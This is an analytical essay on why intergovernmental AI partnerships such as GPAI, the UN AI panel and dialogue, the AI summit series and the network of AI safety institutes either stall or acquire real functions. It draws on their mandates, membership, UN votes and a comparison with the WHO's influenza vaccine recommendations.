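# Why intergovernmental AI partnerships stall or acquire real functions

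## The bodies compared and how to tell whether one has a function

An intergovernmental AI partnership is an arrangement under which governments cooperate on artificial intelligence (AI) over several years without first founding a new international organisation by treaty. Governments have set up several since 2018. Ministers and officials meet in them, scientists write assessments for them, and some have produced principles, reporting forms or methods for testing AI systems. Regulators and companies use some of this work, but some has had no evident user outside the body that produced it. Readers cannot tell which work is used from a list of members or a closing statement.

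### Treaties, staff and money

A treaty organisation is founded on a text that binds its member states under international law. It can hire people, hold money and sign contracts in its own name. Examples are the United Nations (UN), the World Health Organization (WHO) and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly high-income countries that compares national policies and drafts common standards. Leaving one usually takes a formal step. The United States could leave the WHO only after a year's notice, according to Bloomberg Law's *U.S. Role at Risk in Next Flu Vaccine With WHO Withdrawal*.

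A partnership is based on something less formal than a treaty, such as a joint declaration or a mission statement. The rules of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) are in an annex to a 2024 ministerial declaration, and a new country joins by exchanging letters with the OECD, according to the OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. China has preferred a more formal approach. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. The UN's AI bodies don't fit neatly into either category, because the General Assembly created them by resolution inside an existing treaty organisation and can extend them or let them lapse the same way.

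A secretariat is the permanent staff who prepare meetings, draft documents and carry out the work programme. GPAI relies on the OECD's. An organisation's members must pay into its core budget each year. Voluntary contributions come from governments or other donors, who can stop giving and often choose what the money is for. Countries that join GPAI commit to annual dues of EUR 20,000. The expert centres, institutes in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo that support GPAI's experts, depend on national funding instead.

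Many of these bodies decide by consensus, which means that a proposal passes only if no member objects. A government that dislikes a proposal can block it by objecting or let it through by staying silent. GPAI, for example, admits new members by consensus, so any current member can keep an applicant out.

### The bodies

The OECD has worked on AI policy since 2016. In 2019 it adopted its Recommendation on AI, a non-binding set of principles that OECD (2024) calls the first intergovernmental standard on AI.

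France and Canada announced GPAI in 2019 to bring policymakers and AI experts together. It began work in June 2020 with 15 founding members, after the United States dropped its early objections. In July 2024 it joined with the OECD's AI work under the GPAI name. It now has 46 member countries plus the European Union (EU), a plenary that meets twice a year and a pool of more than 500 experts.

The UN Secretary-General appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI (the UN advisory body) in 2023, and it delivered its final report in 2024. Two successors followed in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN panel) has 40 members who, according to UN (2026), serve in a personal capacity and not for any government, company or institution. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the UN dialogue) is a meeting open to all 193 member states. The panel has a three-year mandate,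 while the dialogue's current mandate covers only one more session.

The summit series began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, and a different government has hosted each summit since. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026) reports that hosts drive the agendas, the secretariat is ad hoc, and hosts have been announced through 2028. Switzerland will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

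The last body is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a network of national government offices that study and test advanced AI systems. Nine countries and the European Commission launched it in San Francisco with a mission statement that lists research, testing, guidance and inclusion as its areas of work (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator (UK government, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*). Here, "the Network" refers to the body under either name.

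| Body | Beginning | Later dates |
|---|---|---|
| OECD (AI work) | 2016 | Recommendation on AI 2019, update 2024 |
| GPAI | Announcement 2019; launch June 2020, 15 members | Joint partnership with the OECD from July 2024 |
| UN advisory body | October 2023 | Final report September 2024 |
| UN panel | August 2025 | Preliminary report 1 July 2026; first full report due 2027 |
| UN dialogue | August 2025 | Geneva, 6–7 July 2026; New York, May 2027 |
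| Summit series | Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024; Paris, February 2025; New Delhi, February 2026; Geneva, June 2027 |
| The Network | San Francisco, 21 November 2024 | New name December 2025; first best-practice document July 2026 |

### The use scale

A body has a function when governments, companies or other bodies repeatedly rely on one of its tasks and would have to replace that task if the body stopped. A body stalls when it keeps meeting or publishing but nobody outside it relies on the results. Most cases fall between the two, and a four-step scale helps to place them.

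A body is on the lowest step if it meets, which an agenda, an attendance list or a closing statement is enough to show. Tanner and colleagues counted more than 1,500 written submissions ahead of the UN dialogue's first session, and La Télé reported several thousand participants from over 170 countries. These figures measure what went into the meeting, not what it produced.

A body is on the second step if it publishes, and the published document is enough to show this. The Network's first best-practice document, for example, advises independent evaluators on how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable and draw out what a model can really do. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), names these evaluators as the audience, but this does not show that any of them use the document. The document alone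 would therefore put the Network on this step and no higher.

The third step requires a named outsider who uses an output in a decision. The best evidence is the user's own documents, such as a regulation that adopts the text or a company's test protocol that follows it. A body's own claim that others use its work is weaker evidence. France's AI evaluation institute, a member of the Network, advises evaluators who are short of time to ask first what decision their work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. Asking the same questions afterwards is a fairly good way to tell whether an output was used. A footnote in a policy paper usually doesn't count as use, because the policy would have been the same without the cited work.

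The governments that own these bodies are also their most likely users, so a ministry or regulator counts as an outsider if it decides under its own authority, even if its country is a member. Sister bodies are not outsiders. The same resolution created the UN panel and the UN dialogue, so the panel's presentation of its report to the dialogue shows only that the arrangement worked as designed.

The fourth step is a function, which requires evidence that the same users return repeatedly and depend on the output enough to arrange calendars, contracts or laws around it. Interruptions are especially informative. When a member leaves or money runs short, users may build a substitute, pay to keep the work going or go without, and only going without suggests that they never needed it.

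The scale can place a body too low because officials often use a document without saying so in public. Each placement is therefore the lowest step that the evidence supports. The scale also favors older bodies, because the fourth step requires repetition, which takes years. The UN panel has issued only one report, so it could not have reached that step yet, however good its work.

The scale also does not measure whether the body has made the world better. An output is something the body produces, such as a report or a test method. Use is a decision someone else makes based on that output. An effect is what changes as a result, such as fewer accidents with AI systems. A regulator could adopt a testing guideline in full and find that it detects no problems. Effects are also much harder to trace than use because many other things influence them.

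Declarations, signatures and new members are weak evidence that a body has a function, because a government can supply all of them without using anything the body produces. When GPAI joined with the OECD, the merger combined the members of both, which brought the partnership's membership to 44 countries without any ministry having to read a GPAI report. In June 2026, ten partners joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on supply chains for semiconductors, AI and rare earths, bringing the signatories of its non-binding declaration to 24. The State Department also plans a platform for tracking shipments of chips and minerals, starting with a pilot with Panama's ports and customs authorities. If Panamanian customs officers use the platform to clear cargo, that will be evidence of a function. The ten new signatories may eventually do something similar, but their signatures don't show that they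 will.

### A worked case: choosing the influenza strains

Influenza viruses mutate so fast that last year's vaccine may match this year's viruses poorly, so manufacturers regularly need to update its composition. The WHO made its first annual recommendation on what the vaccine should contain in 1973, according to *Current Opinion in LAIV*, a review article on live influenza vaccines. The WHO now issues two recommendations a year, in February for the northern winter and in September for the southern one.

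WHO's flu vaccine recommendations rely on samples from a laboratory network that dates from 1952 and by 2022 had over 150 laboratories in 127 countries, areas or territories, according to WHO's *New recommendations for the composition of influenza vaccines in 2023* (2022). Samples from patients go to seven larger laboratories, including one at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In February 2026, about 50 scientists met for a week in Istanbul to review data on how the virus was evolving, how well the last vaccine had worked and which strains would be easiest to mass-produce, according to NPR's *Despite U.S. pull out from WHO, reps were (virtually) at the table* (2026). The resulting recommendation, WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2026), lists three strains for each type of vaccine.

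The list is not binding, and each national regulator may approve or modify it, according to another review, *Influenza Viruses and Vaccines*. WHO (2026) states that regulators and companies use the recommendations, but that is its own account, and the regulators' documents are better evidence. Experts at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) concluded that the WHO recommendation "should be followed", and EMA's *Amended EU recommendations for the seasonal influenza vaccine composition* (2026) lists the same strains. In the United States, advisers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) unanimously endorsed the WHO's strains, according to *FDA vaccine advisers recommend adding subclade K to fall shots*, from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre. FDA's *Influenza Vaccine Composition for the 2026-2027 U.S. Influenza Season* (2026) confirms that the agency passed the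 same strains on to manufacturers.

The European document's handling of B/Yamagata, one of the two families of influenza B virus, shows dependence on the WHO more clearly. The WHO has stopped recommending a B/Yamagata strain, so the European experts made no official recommendation for one either, and they referred any manufacturer that still needed one to the WHO's advice from earlier years. Regulators who rely on the WHO's list can still depart from it. American regulators dropped B/Yamagata from the 2024–25 season while the WHO was still recommending it for four-strain vaccines.

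Manufacturers risk their own money on the WHO's choice of strains. They need at least six months to make a season's vaccine, according to CIDRAP's *WHO updates all 3 viral strains*, and cannot wait for the announcement before starting. Beverly Taylor of the vaccine maker CSL Seqirus, speaking for the industry, told FDA advisers in March 2026 that firms start some production "at risk" before the strains are known. They also need candidate viruses, which are versions of the recommended strains that grow well in production, and reagents to test the vaccine's potency. Regulatory laboratories prepare the reagents once the choice is final. *Current Opinion in LAIV* reports that manufacturers prepare dozens of strains and finalise one.

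The United States also interrupted the arrangement when it left the WHO on 22 January 2026. It had been giving the organization more than $680 million a year. The WHO pays to ship virus samples between laboratories, and with the American money gone, shipments had already dropped in 2025. Other high-income countries then paid for their own shipments so the WHO could spend its remaining money on samples from poorer countries, and the number of viruses shared rose again. The CDC joined the Istanbul meeting by video, although the US government insisted that this did not change the withdrawal.

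Jennifer Nuzzo, an epidemiologist at Brown University, told NPR that this showed "the irreplaceable nature of these multi-country networks". Dan Jernigan, a former senior CDC official, described a more self-interested motive, that countries want the viruses circulating at home to be represented in the vaccine. These explanations can both be true, because nobody would seek influence over a list that no one used. But this was only a partial test, since the network kept running after one member left, and it does not show what regulators would do without any list.

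A body can have a function in one task and perform another with no result. In September 2022 the WHO recommended an H5N1 bird flu virus from Africa as a candidate for pandemic vaccines. Taylor told the FDA advisers that manufacturers still had no access to it three and a half years later, because the virus had come through animal surveillance and fell under different sharing rules.

The 2025–26 season shows that advice can be widely followed and still have limited effect. Regulators and companies followed the WHO's advice as usual, but scientists noticed a new variant, subclade K, in October 2025, after manufacturers had already made and distributed the northern hemisphere's vaccine. CIDRAP reported that the vaccine reduced outpatient visits for influenza among American adults by only 22% to 34%, though Canadian researchers found it more protective than they had feared. Fewer Americans were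 also getting vaccinated. Manufacturers distributed 134.6 million doses that season, down from 173.8 million in 2019–20.

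## What governments agreed each body should do

Governments have rarely given an AI partnership instructions as definite as those of the scientists who advise the WHO on influenza, who know what they have to produce, when and for whom. A body's mandate is the agreed text on what it should do and may not do. GPAI's mandate changed considerably between the first proposal in 2018 and the launch in 2020, and governments and experts then disagreed about what it meant.

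### From a climate-style panel to a partnership

In June 2018, just before Canada hosted the summit of the G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies, Canadian Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and French President Emmanuel Macron announced the idea of an international study group on AI. They wanted it to include experts from government, industry and civil society and to become "the global reference" on AI, according to Mila's *Signing of the Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence*. By December the study group had become the International Panel on AI. Its model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, as Simonite reported in *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* (2020).

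Under the proposed mandate, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, the panel's analysis was meant to guide both "AI policy development" and responsible use of the technology. Suggested themes included data privacy, the future of work, and governance and law. The panel would also follow the work of the G7, the OECD and the UN and look for gaps. Members were to request the reports and assessments, so a government that asked for a report would have at least some reason to read it.

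The Trump administration stayed out of GPAI at first, objecting that too much focus on regulation would hamper American innovation, according to WIC News' *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China* (2020), a reprint of an Associated Press story. Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), the fullest insider account of GPAI's early years, reports that Canada and France saw the panel as a check on the free-wheeling American approach. This may also have been a reason the US stayed out.

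Andrew Wyckoff, who wrote that account, directed the OECD's work on science, technology and innovation for more than a decade, and his directorate hosted GPAI, according to his Brookings staff profile, *Andrew Wyckoff*. He retired in July 2023, according to the OECD's *Andrew Wyckoff*. He was well placed to see what went wrong, but he also had reason to favor an account that reflects well on the OECD, as his does.

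The United States joined GPAI in May 2020, after a year of negotiations and changes to the group's scope. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, told the Associated Press that the Americans had worked hard to establish that GPAI would not be a "standard-setting or policy-making body". He also presented it as a counter to China, which he accused of "twisting technology" in ways that threaten civil liberties. In an opinion piece that the White House (2020) reposted, he described GPAI as a chance for democracies to shape how AI develops. Wyckoff adds that the administration wanted to influence the new body from within.

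Even the American description of GPAI included an advisory role. Kratsios said that GPAI would study AI and make recommendations to encourage technologies that respect privacy and civil liberties, according to a Bloomberg report in the South China Morning Post. A year earlier, the OECD had said that the partnership would "inform policy debates" with long-term thinking from scientists and other experts, as quoted in Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020).

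The new name was in use nine months before the United States joined. G7 leaders acknowledged a "Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence" at Biarritz in August 2019, according to the launch announcement that the French Chamber of Commerce in Singapore reposted as *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. Wyckoff writes that US membership led to the change because the administration wanted no association with the IPCC and climate change. The dates rule out membership as the cause, but American objections during the negotiations could still have led to the new name, which would fit the rest of his account.

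Wyckoff also dates the two G7 presidencies a year early. Canada held the presidency in 2018 (Government of Canada, *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use*, 2019) and France in 2019. These errors are small, but his sequence of events needs checking against documents from the time.

The partnership adopted the OECD's Recommendation on AI as its common basis. In GPAI's *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the fifteen founders promised to support AI consistent with human rights and democratic values "as elaborated in the OECD Recommendation on AI". According to Wyckoff, the Americans had suggested using the Recommendation. This spared the founders a negotiation over values and bound countries outside the OECD to the same principles when they joined.

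By the time GPAI launched, another organisation had already written the norms. OECD's *The Global Partnership on AI takes off*, published at the launch, said the OECD would lead "international policy development" and GPAI would contribute a "technical discourse on AI". GPAI's pilots and experiments would strengthen the evidence for the OECD's policy analysis. Under the 2018 mandate, the panel had seemed likely to do much of that analysis itself.

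### What GPAI could and could not do

Paragraph 7 of GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022), a revised text that its council of member governments approved in Tokyo, limits GPAI's policy work. GPAI was to focus on "the application of AI and the implementation of the principles" "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy". Those principles are in an annex and restate the OECD's. The next sentence rules out work on "issues of national defence".

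In *Going Nuclear?*, an essay comparing the governance of AI and nuclear technology, Backovsky and Bryson trace the limit on norms to a demand from the Trump administration. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin, was one of GPAI's first experts, nominated by Germany. The administration left office in January 2021, so something close to paragraph 7 was probably in the rules from the start. Their account also matches what Kratsios told reporters in May 2020.

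Other parts of the terms point the other way. GPAI's projects should "help inform" members' "policy-making". Working groups may make practical recommendations on how to apply and adopt AI, and ministers may issue public recommendations based on the experts' work. GPAI also assesses scientific, technical and socio-economic information about AI's impacts "on a comprehensive, objective, open, and transparent basis". That phrase comes almost word for word from the principles of the IPCC, the climate panel that GPAI's name no longer echoes.

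The 2022 terms also give GPAI part of the panel's 2018 mission in the same words, to "support and guide the responsible adoption of AI". They omit the promise to guide AI policy development.

The distinction between application and policy is hard to maintain in practice. If a group of experts studies how hospitals should check a diagnostic system before using it, a checklist for hospitals counts as application, but a recommendation that the law require the checklist counts as policy, even though the research behind both may be identical. Paragraph 7 does not settle how to classify such a project, so somebody had to decide case by case.

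That job fell largely to the steering committee, which drew up work plans. According to Backovsky and Bryson, the clause originally meant only that GPAI would not have the kind of power to set norms that the EU has. But for at least its first three years, the committee took it to mean that experts could not study AI governance at all. Backovsky and Bryson call this "an astonishing interpretation" to outsiders, including some at the UN, who had thought that governance was the point of GPAI.

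In November 2021, that committee had five government representatives and six members from outside government, according to GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021). Governments therefore lacked a majority, which complicates the explanation that they silenced the experts. The council of ministers had the final say over GPAI, so the members from outside government may have anticipated what it would accept. Or they may have agreed that a young body should avoid a subject that had nearly kept the United States out.

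### Experts who expected to advise

Experts joined GPAI believing they would make policy recommendations and take part in international policymaking, according to Brookings. Several governments, including the United States and some large European countries, insisted from the outset that officials should make policy at places such as the OECD and the European Commission. They wanted GPAI to supply practical technical tools, under the slogan "from policy to practice". Wyckoff thinks this misunderstanding frustrated the experts and led to a "dearth of useful outputs", and suggests it may have been GPAI's most basic problem.

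The experts had good reason for their impression. In November 2020, GPAI (2020) advertised cooperation "on applied AI issues so that together we can shape the global agenda", which promises both applied work and influence over the agenda. In an FAQ published a year later, GPAI said it would bridge theory and practice while the OECD provided policy leadership, but also that its experts would write annual reports and recommendations.

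In Backovsky and Bryson's account, GPAI's experts had to choose their own problems for most of the year and work on them for as long as they would volunteer, though GPAI expected about six to eight hours a month. It was unclear at first what they should produce, but they ended up producing reports. In most countries they had little contact with the authorities that had nominated them. At the first two annual meetings they sat in the audience, cut off from the governments they were supposed to advise. Japan improved this when it hosted the 2022 meeting.

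This differed greatly from the 2018 plan, in which members would request the reports. The 2022 terms tie projects to members' priorities and let ministers approve the themes, but approving a theme is a much weaker commitment than asking a question. Backovsky and Bryson contrast GPAI with organisations that briefly bring experts together to answer known questions, then write up the policy themselves. Bryson was one of the frustrated experts, and she and Backovsky acknowledge in their essay that some of her colleagues thrived and did excellent work.

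The expert group's own 2022 report, GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report*, supports most of this. Its overarching priority for 2023 is a stronger relationship between experts and member governments, and the group asks governments to choose projects from the next work plan that they would like to adopt. Joanna Shields, the group's outgoing chair, wrote that GPAI needed "to better empower our experts" and that governments should turn the research into practical action, which suggests that members were not yet using the work.

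The report also shows that some experts still envisaged a larger role for GPAI. Shields wrote of GPAI's role to "set the standards" for using AI, two years after Kratsios promised that it would not be a standard-setting body. The experts recommended that governments consider the merits of a formal AI regulation framework or industry guidelines. They also wanted data protection law and economic regulation to reflect a broader idea of data rights.

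These recommendations are hard to reconcile with a complete ban on studying governance. One working group was named for data governance, and the terms of reference gave it a mandate to "provide expertise on data governance" (GPAI, 2025). The committee most likely applied its restrictive reading to proposals for new projects but not to the annual report. Experts could recommend regulation in the report because no government had to endorse what they wrote. Its disclaimer says that it reflects the experts' personal opinions and not necessarily the views of GPAI or its members.

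The mandate also did not keep GPAI away from new technology. The 2022 report already listed the societal implications of foundation models among the experts' priorities. Generative AI systems such as chatbots rely on these large models, which developers train on broad data and adapt to many uses. In May 2023 the G7 began the Hiroshima process, which led to a voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI. Backovsky and Bryson wrote that the G7 had given GPAI the task of driving the process, while Brookings describes a smaller role, supporting it alongside the OECD. Either way, G7 governments that had agreed to keep GPAI out of policy gave it policy work.

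### A report, a testing programme and a theme for each host

The UN advisory body had a much shorter brief. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked people from government, business and civil society for proposals on governing AI worldwide "in the service of humanity", according to the Taipei Times (2024). The subject was very broad, but the body only had to write recommendations and could finish by delivering a report, which it did within a year. Nobody could object that it had strayed into policy, because Guterres had asked for policy proposals. It had no power to adopt them, but one, a scientific panel, later became the UN panel.

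The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), a draft from July 2025, confines the UN panel and the UN dialogue to the non-military domain, a restriction they share with GPAI. Excluding defence makes it easier for rival states to take part together, but it also removes some of the most dangerous uses of AI from the agenda.

The Network's mandate is technical. It grew out of a statement of intent that governments made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and its members describe their institutes as "technical organisations". The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) sets out four areas:

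- In research, members plan to study the risks and capabilities of advanced AI and share the most relevant results.
- In testing, they plan to work towards common best practices, which "may include" joint exercises.
- In guidance, they plan to facilitate shared approaches to matters such as interpreting test results.
- In inclusion, they plan to share information and technical tools with countries in all regions and at all levels of development.

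This is closer to an instruction than anything in GPAI's terms. A reader can tell that a common method for testing models would count as success and that a report on the future of work would not. But each of the four paragraphs begins with a plan and contains "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The statement has no deadlines and does not commit any institute to share a particular result, so the Network could do very little for years without breaching it. Some of this caution is understandable, since each institute also answers to its own government and may hold confidential information from companies.

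The summit series has no lasting mandate because each host chooses the theme, and the titles have changed as a result. The United Kingdom held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and Seoul followed with an AI Seoul Summit that continued the work on safety science. France called its 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in 2026.

The agendas changed with the titles, though observers disagree about when. In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green date the change to the Paris meeting. They welcomed the shift away from discussion of AI safety, which had focused on threats to human existence, but considered the summit as a whole a missed opportunity. The Paris statement dealt with international coordination, market monopolies and sustainability, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. Investment was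 also prominent, and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a €200 billion plan for AI research and infrastructure at the meeting.

*Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) places the larger change at the New Delhi summit. It groups the first three summits as meetings about frontier risks, safety research, safety networks and AI in the public interest. New Delhi put the needs of countries outside the rich world first, and its declaration concerned sovereignty, wider access to AI resources and support for locally relevant innovation. Placing the larger change in Paris is also defensible, because that summit gave safety a lower priority.

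Rotating the theme gives each host a reason to invest in its own meeting, and it gave governments that cared little about existential risk a summit on subjects that mattered to them. But it also weakens continuity. Hickok and colleagues found no multi-year agenda and no framework for tracking commitments from one summit to the next, and they doubt that India's priorities will survive the move to Geneva. Hosts also face little risk of failure, because each chooses its own theme and that theme lapses when the summit ends.

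Such a loose arrangement is also easy to sign. Kratsios, by then a White House technology adviser, said in New Delhi in February 2026 that the administration would "totally reject global governance of AI", and Common Dreams expected the United States to stay out of the declaration. But the United States and China were among the more than 90 countries that signed, according to Hickok and colleagues. Signing did not contradict Kratsios's statement, because the declaration was voluntary and set up no mechanism to check whether anyone carried it out.

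### Narrow subjects and definite tasks

GPAI's mandate was narrow in the subjects it excluded, but it didn't ask for one particular thing. Paragraph 7 ruled out norms, policy and defence, but the list of deliverables was "Reports, tools, systems, datasets, or other outputs", which almost any document would satisfy. The restriction therefore did little to help GPAI produce something that a particular government was waiting for, though it did make success easier to declare. Wyckoff's example of GPAI's "most demonstrable success" is its growth from 15 founding members to 29, which shows diplomatic skill but not that anyone used its work.

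His comparison with the OECD suggests that a broad mandate doesn't have to be a handicap. While GPAI's experts argued about their purpose, the OECD produced a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a project to define and track AI incidents. It was free to work on policy, yet each of these products was specific. According to Brookings, experts who wanted concrete progress gradually turned to the OECD. He is a former OECD director praising his old department, and the OECD also had permanent staff and steadier funding. Still, the products are concrete enough that their use can be checked in later sections.

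The UN advisory body fits the same pattern, since it had a vast subject but only one report to write. The Network fits less easily, because its subject is narrow and fairly well defined, yet its first best-practice document appeared about twenty months after the mission statement. A technical remit probably helped the institutes agree on a text, but without a deadline or a named user, it did not make them work quickly.

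This is also evidence for the rival explanation, that powerful governments decide the outcome. Restricting GPAI's mandate was one of the concessions made to bring in the United States. Had Canada and France kept the original mandate, they might have had a panel with a clearer role but without the country where many of the leading AI companies are based, and we don't know whether more people would have read its advice. American pressure explains the limits on what GPAI could do, but not why the members who were still free to ask for practical tools so rarely said which ones they needed.

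The 2024 merger largely reversed the arrangement. According to Brookings, GPAI's work now has a direct channel into the OECD's policy recommendations, which is roughly what the experts had originally wanted. The applied projects that were once GPAI's main purpose have moved to the expert centres, where they complement "the core GPAI mission", according to the OECD's *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community*.

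## Membership and the backing of powerful governments

American officials narrowed GPAI's mandate before the United States had joined. If one government can do that, what these bodies achieve may depend more on who belongs to them and which governments want them to work than on how they are designed.

### Who can join

According to the OECD, a country that wants to join GPAI must adhere to the Recommendation on AI, show that it has taken a proactive role in advancing responsible AI "grounded in human rights", and show that it can nominate experts who know the subject. Every existing member must then agree to admit it.

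These rules account for little of GPAI's recent growth. It grew from 15 founding members to 29 before the merger (both figures count the EU). The merger then raised the total to 44 countries at once by bringing in every OECD country that had not yet joined. All 38 OECD countries now belong, along with Argentina, Brazil, India, Malta, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Only Malta and Saudi Arabia have joined since the merger. Ministers at GPAI's council meeting in February 2026 welcomed the two as a sign of momentum, according to GPAI (2026). Saudi Arabia's admission suggests that members interpret the human rights condition generously. Senegal is the only member from sub-Saharan Africa, and China does not belong.

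Every UN member may attend the UN dialogue, but attending costs money. In November 2026 Zambia abstained on a UN text about AI because nobody had secured the resources for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the dialogue's second session, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

The Network is the smallest of the bodies, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India are not members.

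### Who signed at the summits

The summit series has no members. The host invites governments, and each decides at the end whether to put its name to the text.

| Summit | Text | Signatories | Notable refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration, for leaders | 10 countries and the EU | None; the leaders' session was small |
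| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60, including China and India | US and UK |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Leaders' declaration | More than 90 countries, including the US and China | None among the leading AI powers |

Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris summit's statement on different grounds. A British government spokesperson said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. US Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off.

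Neither refusal predicted what the two governments did next. The United Kingdom took over coordination of the Network ten months after Paris. The United States signed in New Delhi, at the same summit where Kratsios rejected global governance of AI.

The texts in the table that require less of their signatories have more of them. Bletchley's signatories agreed that the most advanced models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and that they would work together to understand it. New Delhi attracted three times as many countries with a voluntary text about access and development. A longer list of signatories is therefore no sign of stronger backing. The growth also does not prove that the organizers lowered their ambitions to collect signatures, since it is partly due to India inviting more governments.

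### The vote on the UN panel

The General Assembly created the UN panel and the UN dialogue in August 2025 without a vote. When it met on 12 February 2026 to appoint the 40 experts Guterres had recommended for the panel, the United States asked for a recorded vote. According to the UN's summary of the meeting, 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted with Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

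The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The panel's job is to write an annual assessment of existing research, and it has no power to regulate. Her objection therefore makes most sense as a concern about where such assessments might lead.

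Ukraine's reason was much narrower. It supported the panel and had joined the EU's statement welcoming it, but objected to Russia's nominee, who it said helped manage a leading Russian state bank. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, regretted that anyone had called a vote, as did Mexico. The British delegate voted in favour and asked the panel to publish its rules for handling evidence and disagreement, because whether anyone used its reports would depend on trust in its independence.

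The decision rule mattered here because the Assembly appoints by majority, so two votes against could not block the list. Under GPAI's consensus rule, the American objection alone would have been enough to block it. But the vote settled only that the panel would exist. The United States can still decline to read its reports, and American companies hold much of the information the panel would need.

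The broad majority did not last on other AI questions. In late November 2026 the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic resolutions, approved a Russian draft on the UN's role in AI by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The draft affirms that role for non-military uses of AI in development and addresses support for the panel and the dialogue. This time the EU, Britain, Canada, Japan and Switzerland voted with the United States, mostly for procedural reasons, according to EconoTimes. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN review before its substantive discussions had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, raised mainly procedural objections too. Mexico voted in favour but asked everyone to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given the two bodies. Given these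 procedural objections, the 57 votes against the draft were not all votes against the panel, which most of those governments had supported nine months earlier.

### Small groups and universal ones

Supporters of small groups argue that a few governments with similar aims can agree quickly and go into technical detail. The Network is their best example. Its founders launched it in San Francisco six months after their statement of intent in Seoul. After all UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, the UN took eleven months to turn it into a resolution creating the panel, and nearly six more to appoint anyone to it.

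The gap is narrower if measured by first documents instead of launches. The UN panel started from nothing and published its preliminary report, a survey of the field, in July 2026, about 21 months after the Compact. The Network, a group of ten, published its first best-practice document the same month, 26 months after the Seoul statement. The Network therefore took about five months longer, though the comparison is a little unfair because its members had also run joint tests in the meantime.

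Shared aims are probably the better argument. Tanner and colleagues report that before the UN dialogue's first session, governments ranked capacity-building first among their concerns, while most other groups that made submissions ranked safety first. Capacity-building here means help for countries that lack the computing power and trained people to use AI. The dialogue has to address both priorities. The Network's members start from a common subject, the testing of advanced models, and do not need to settle whether it matters more than access to AI.

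Similar governments can also diverge. Scott (2026), in *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift*, reports that the EU, the United States and Canada published competing AI plans within three days in June 2026. The American plan was meant to preserve American dominance, while the European plan was meant to reduce dependence on American companies. Two years earlier, the same group had made relatively firm commitments on the harms of generative AI.

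The case for universal bodies starts with the countries that smaller ones leave out. The UN advisory body found that 118 of the UN's 193 member states, mostly in the Global South, took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) connects this gap with China's appeal to those countries. Even if ten governments write a technically excellent standard, a ministry in a country that had no part in it may see no reason to adopt it. This is a prediction, and so far no one has shown that governments adopt UN work on AI more readily because they took part in it.

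China's participation matters too. The United States has roughly 75% of the computing power among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to the UN panel's preliminary report, as cited by Tanner and colleagues. GPAI and the Network include the United States but not China. Only the UN bodies and the summits have regularly included both.

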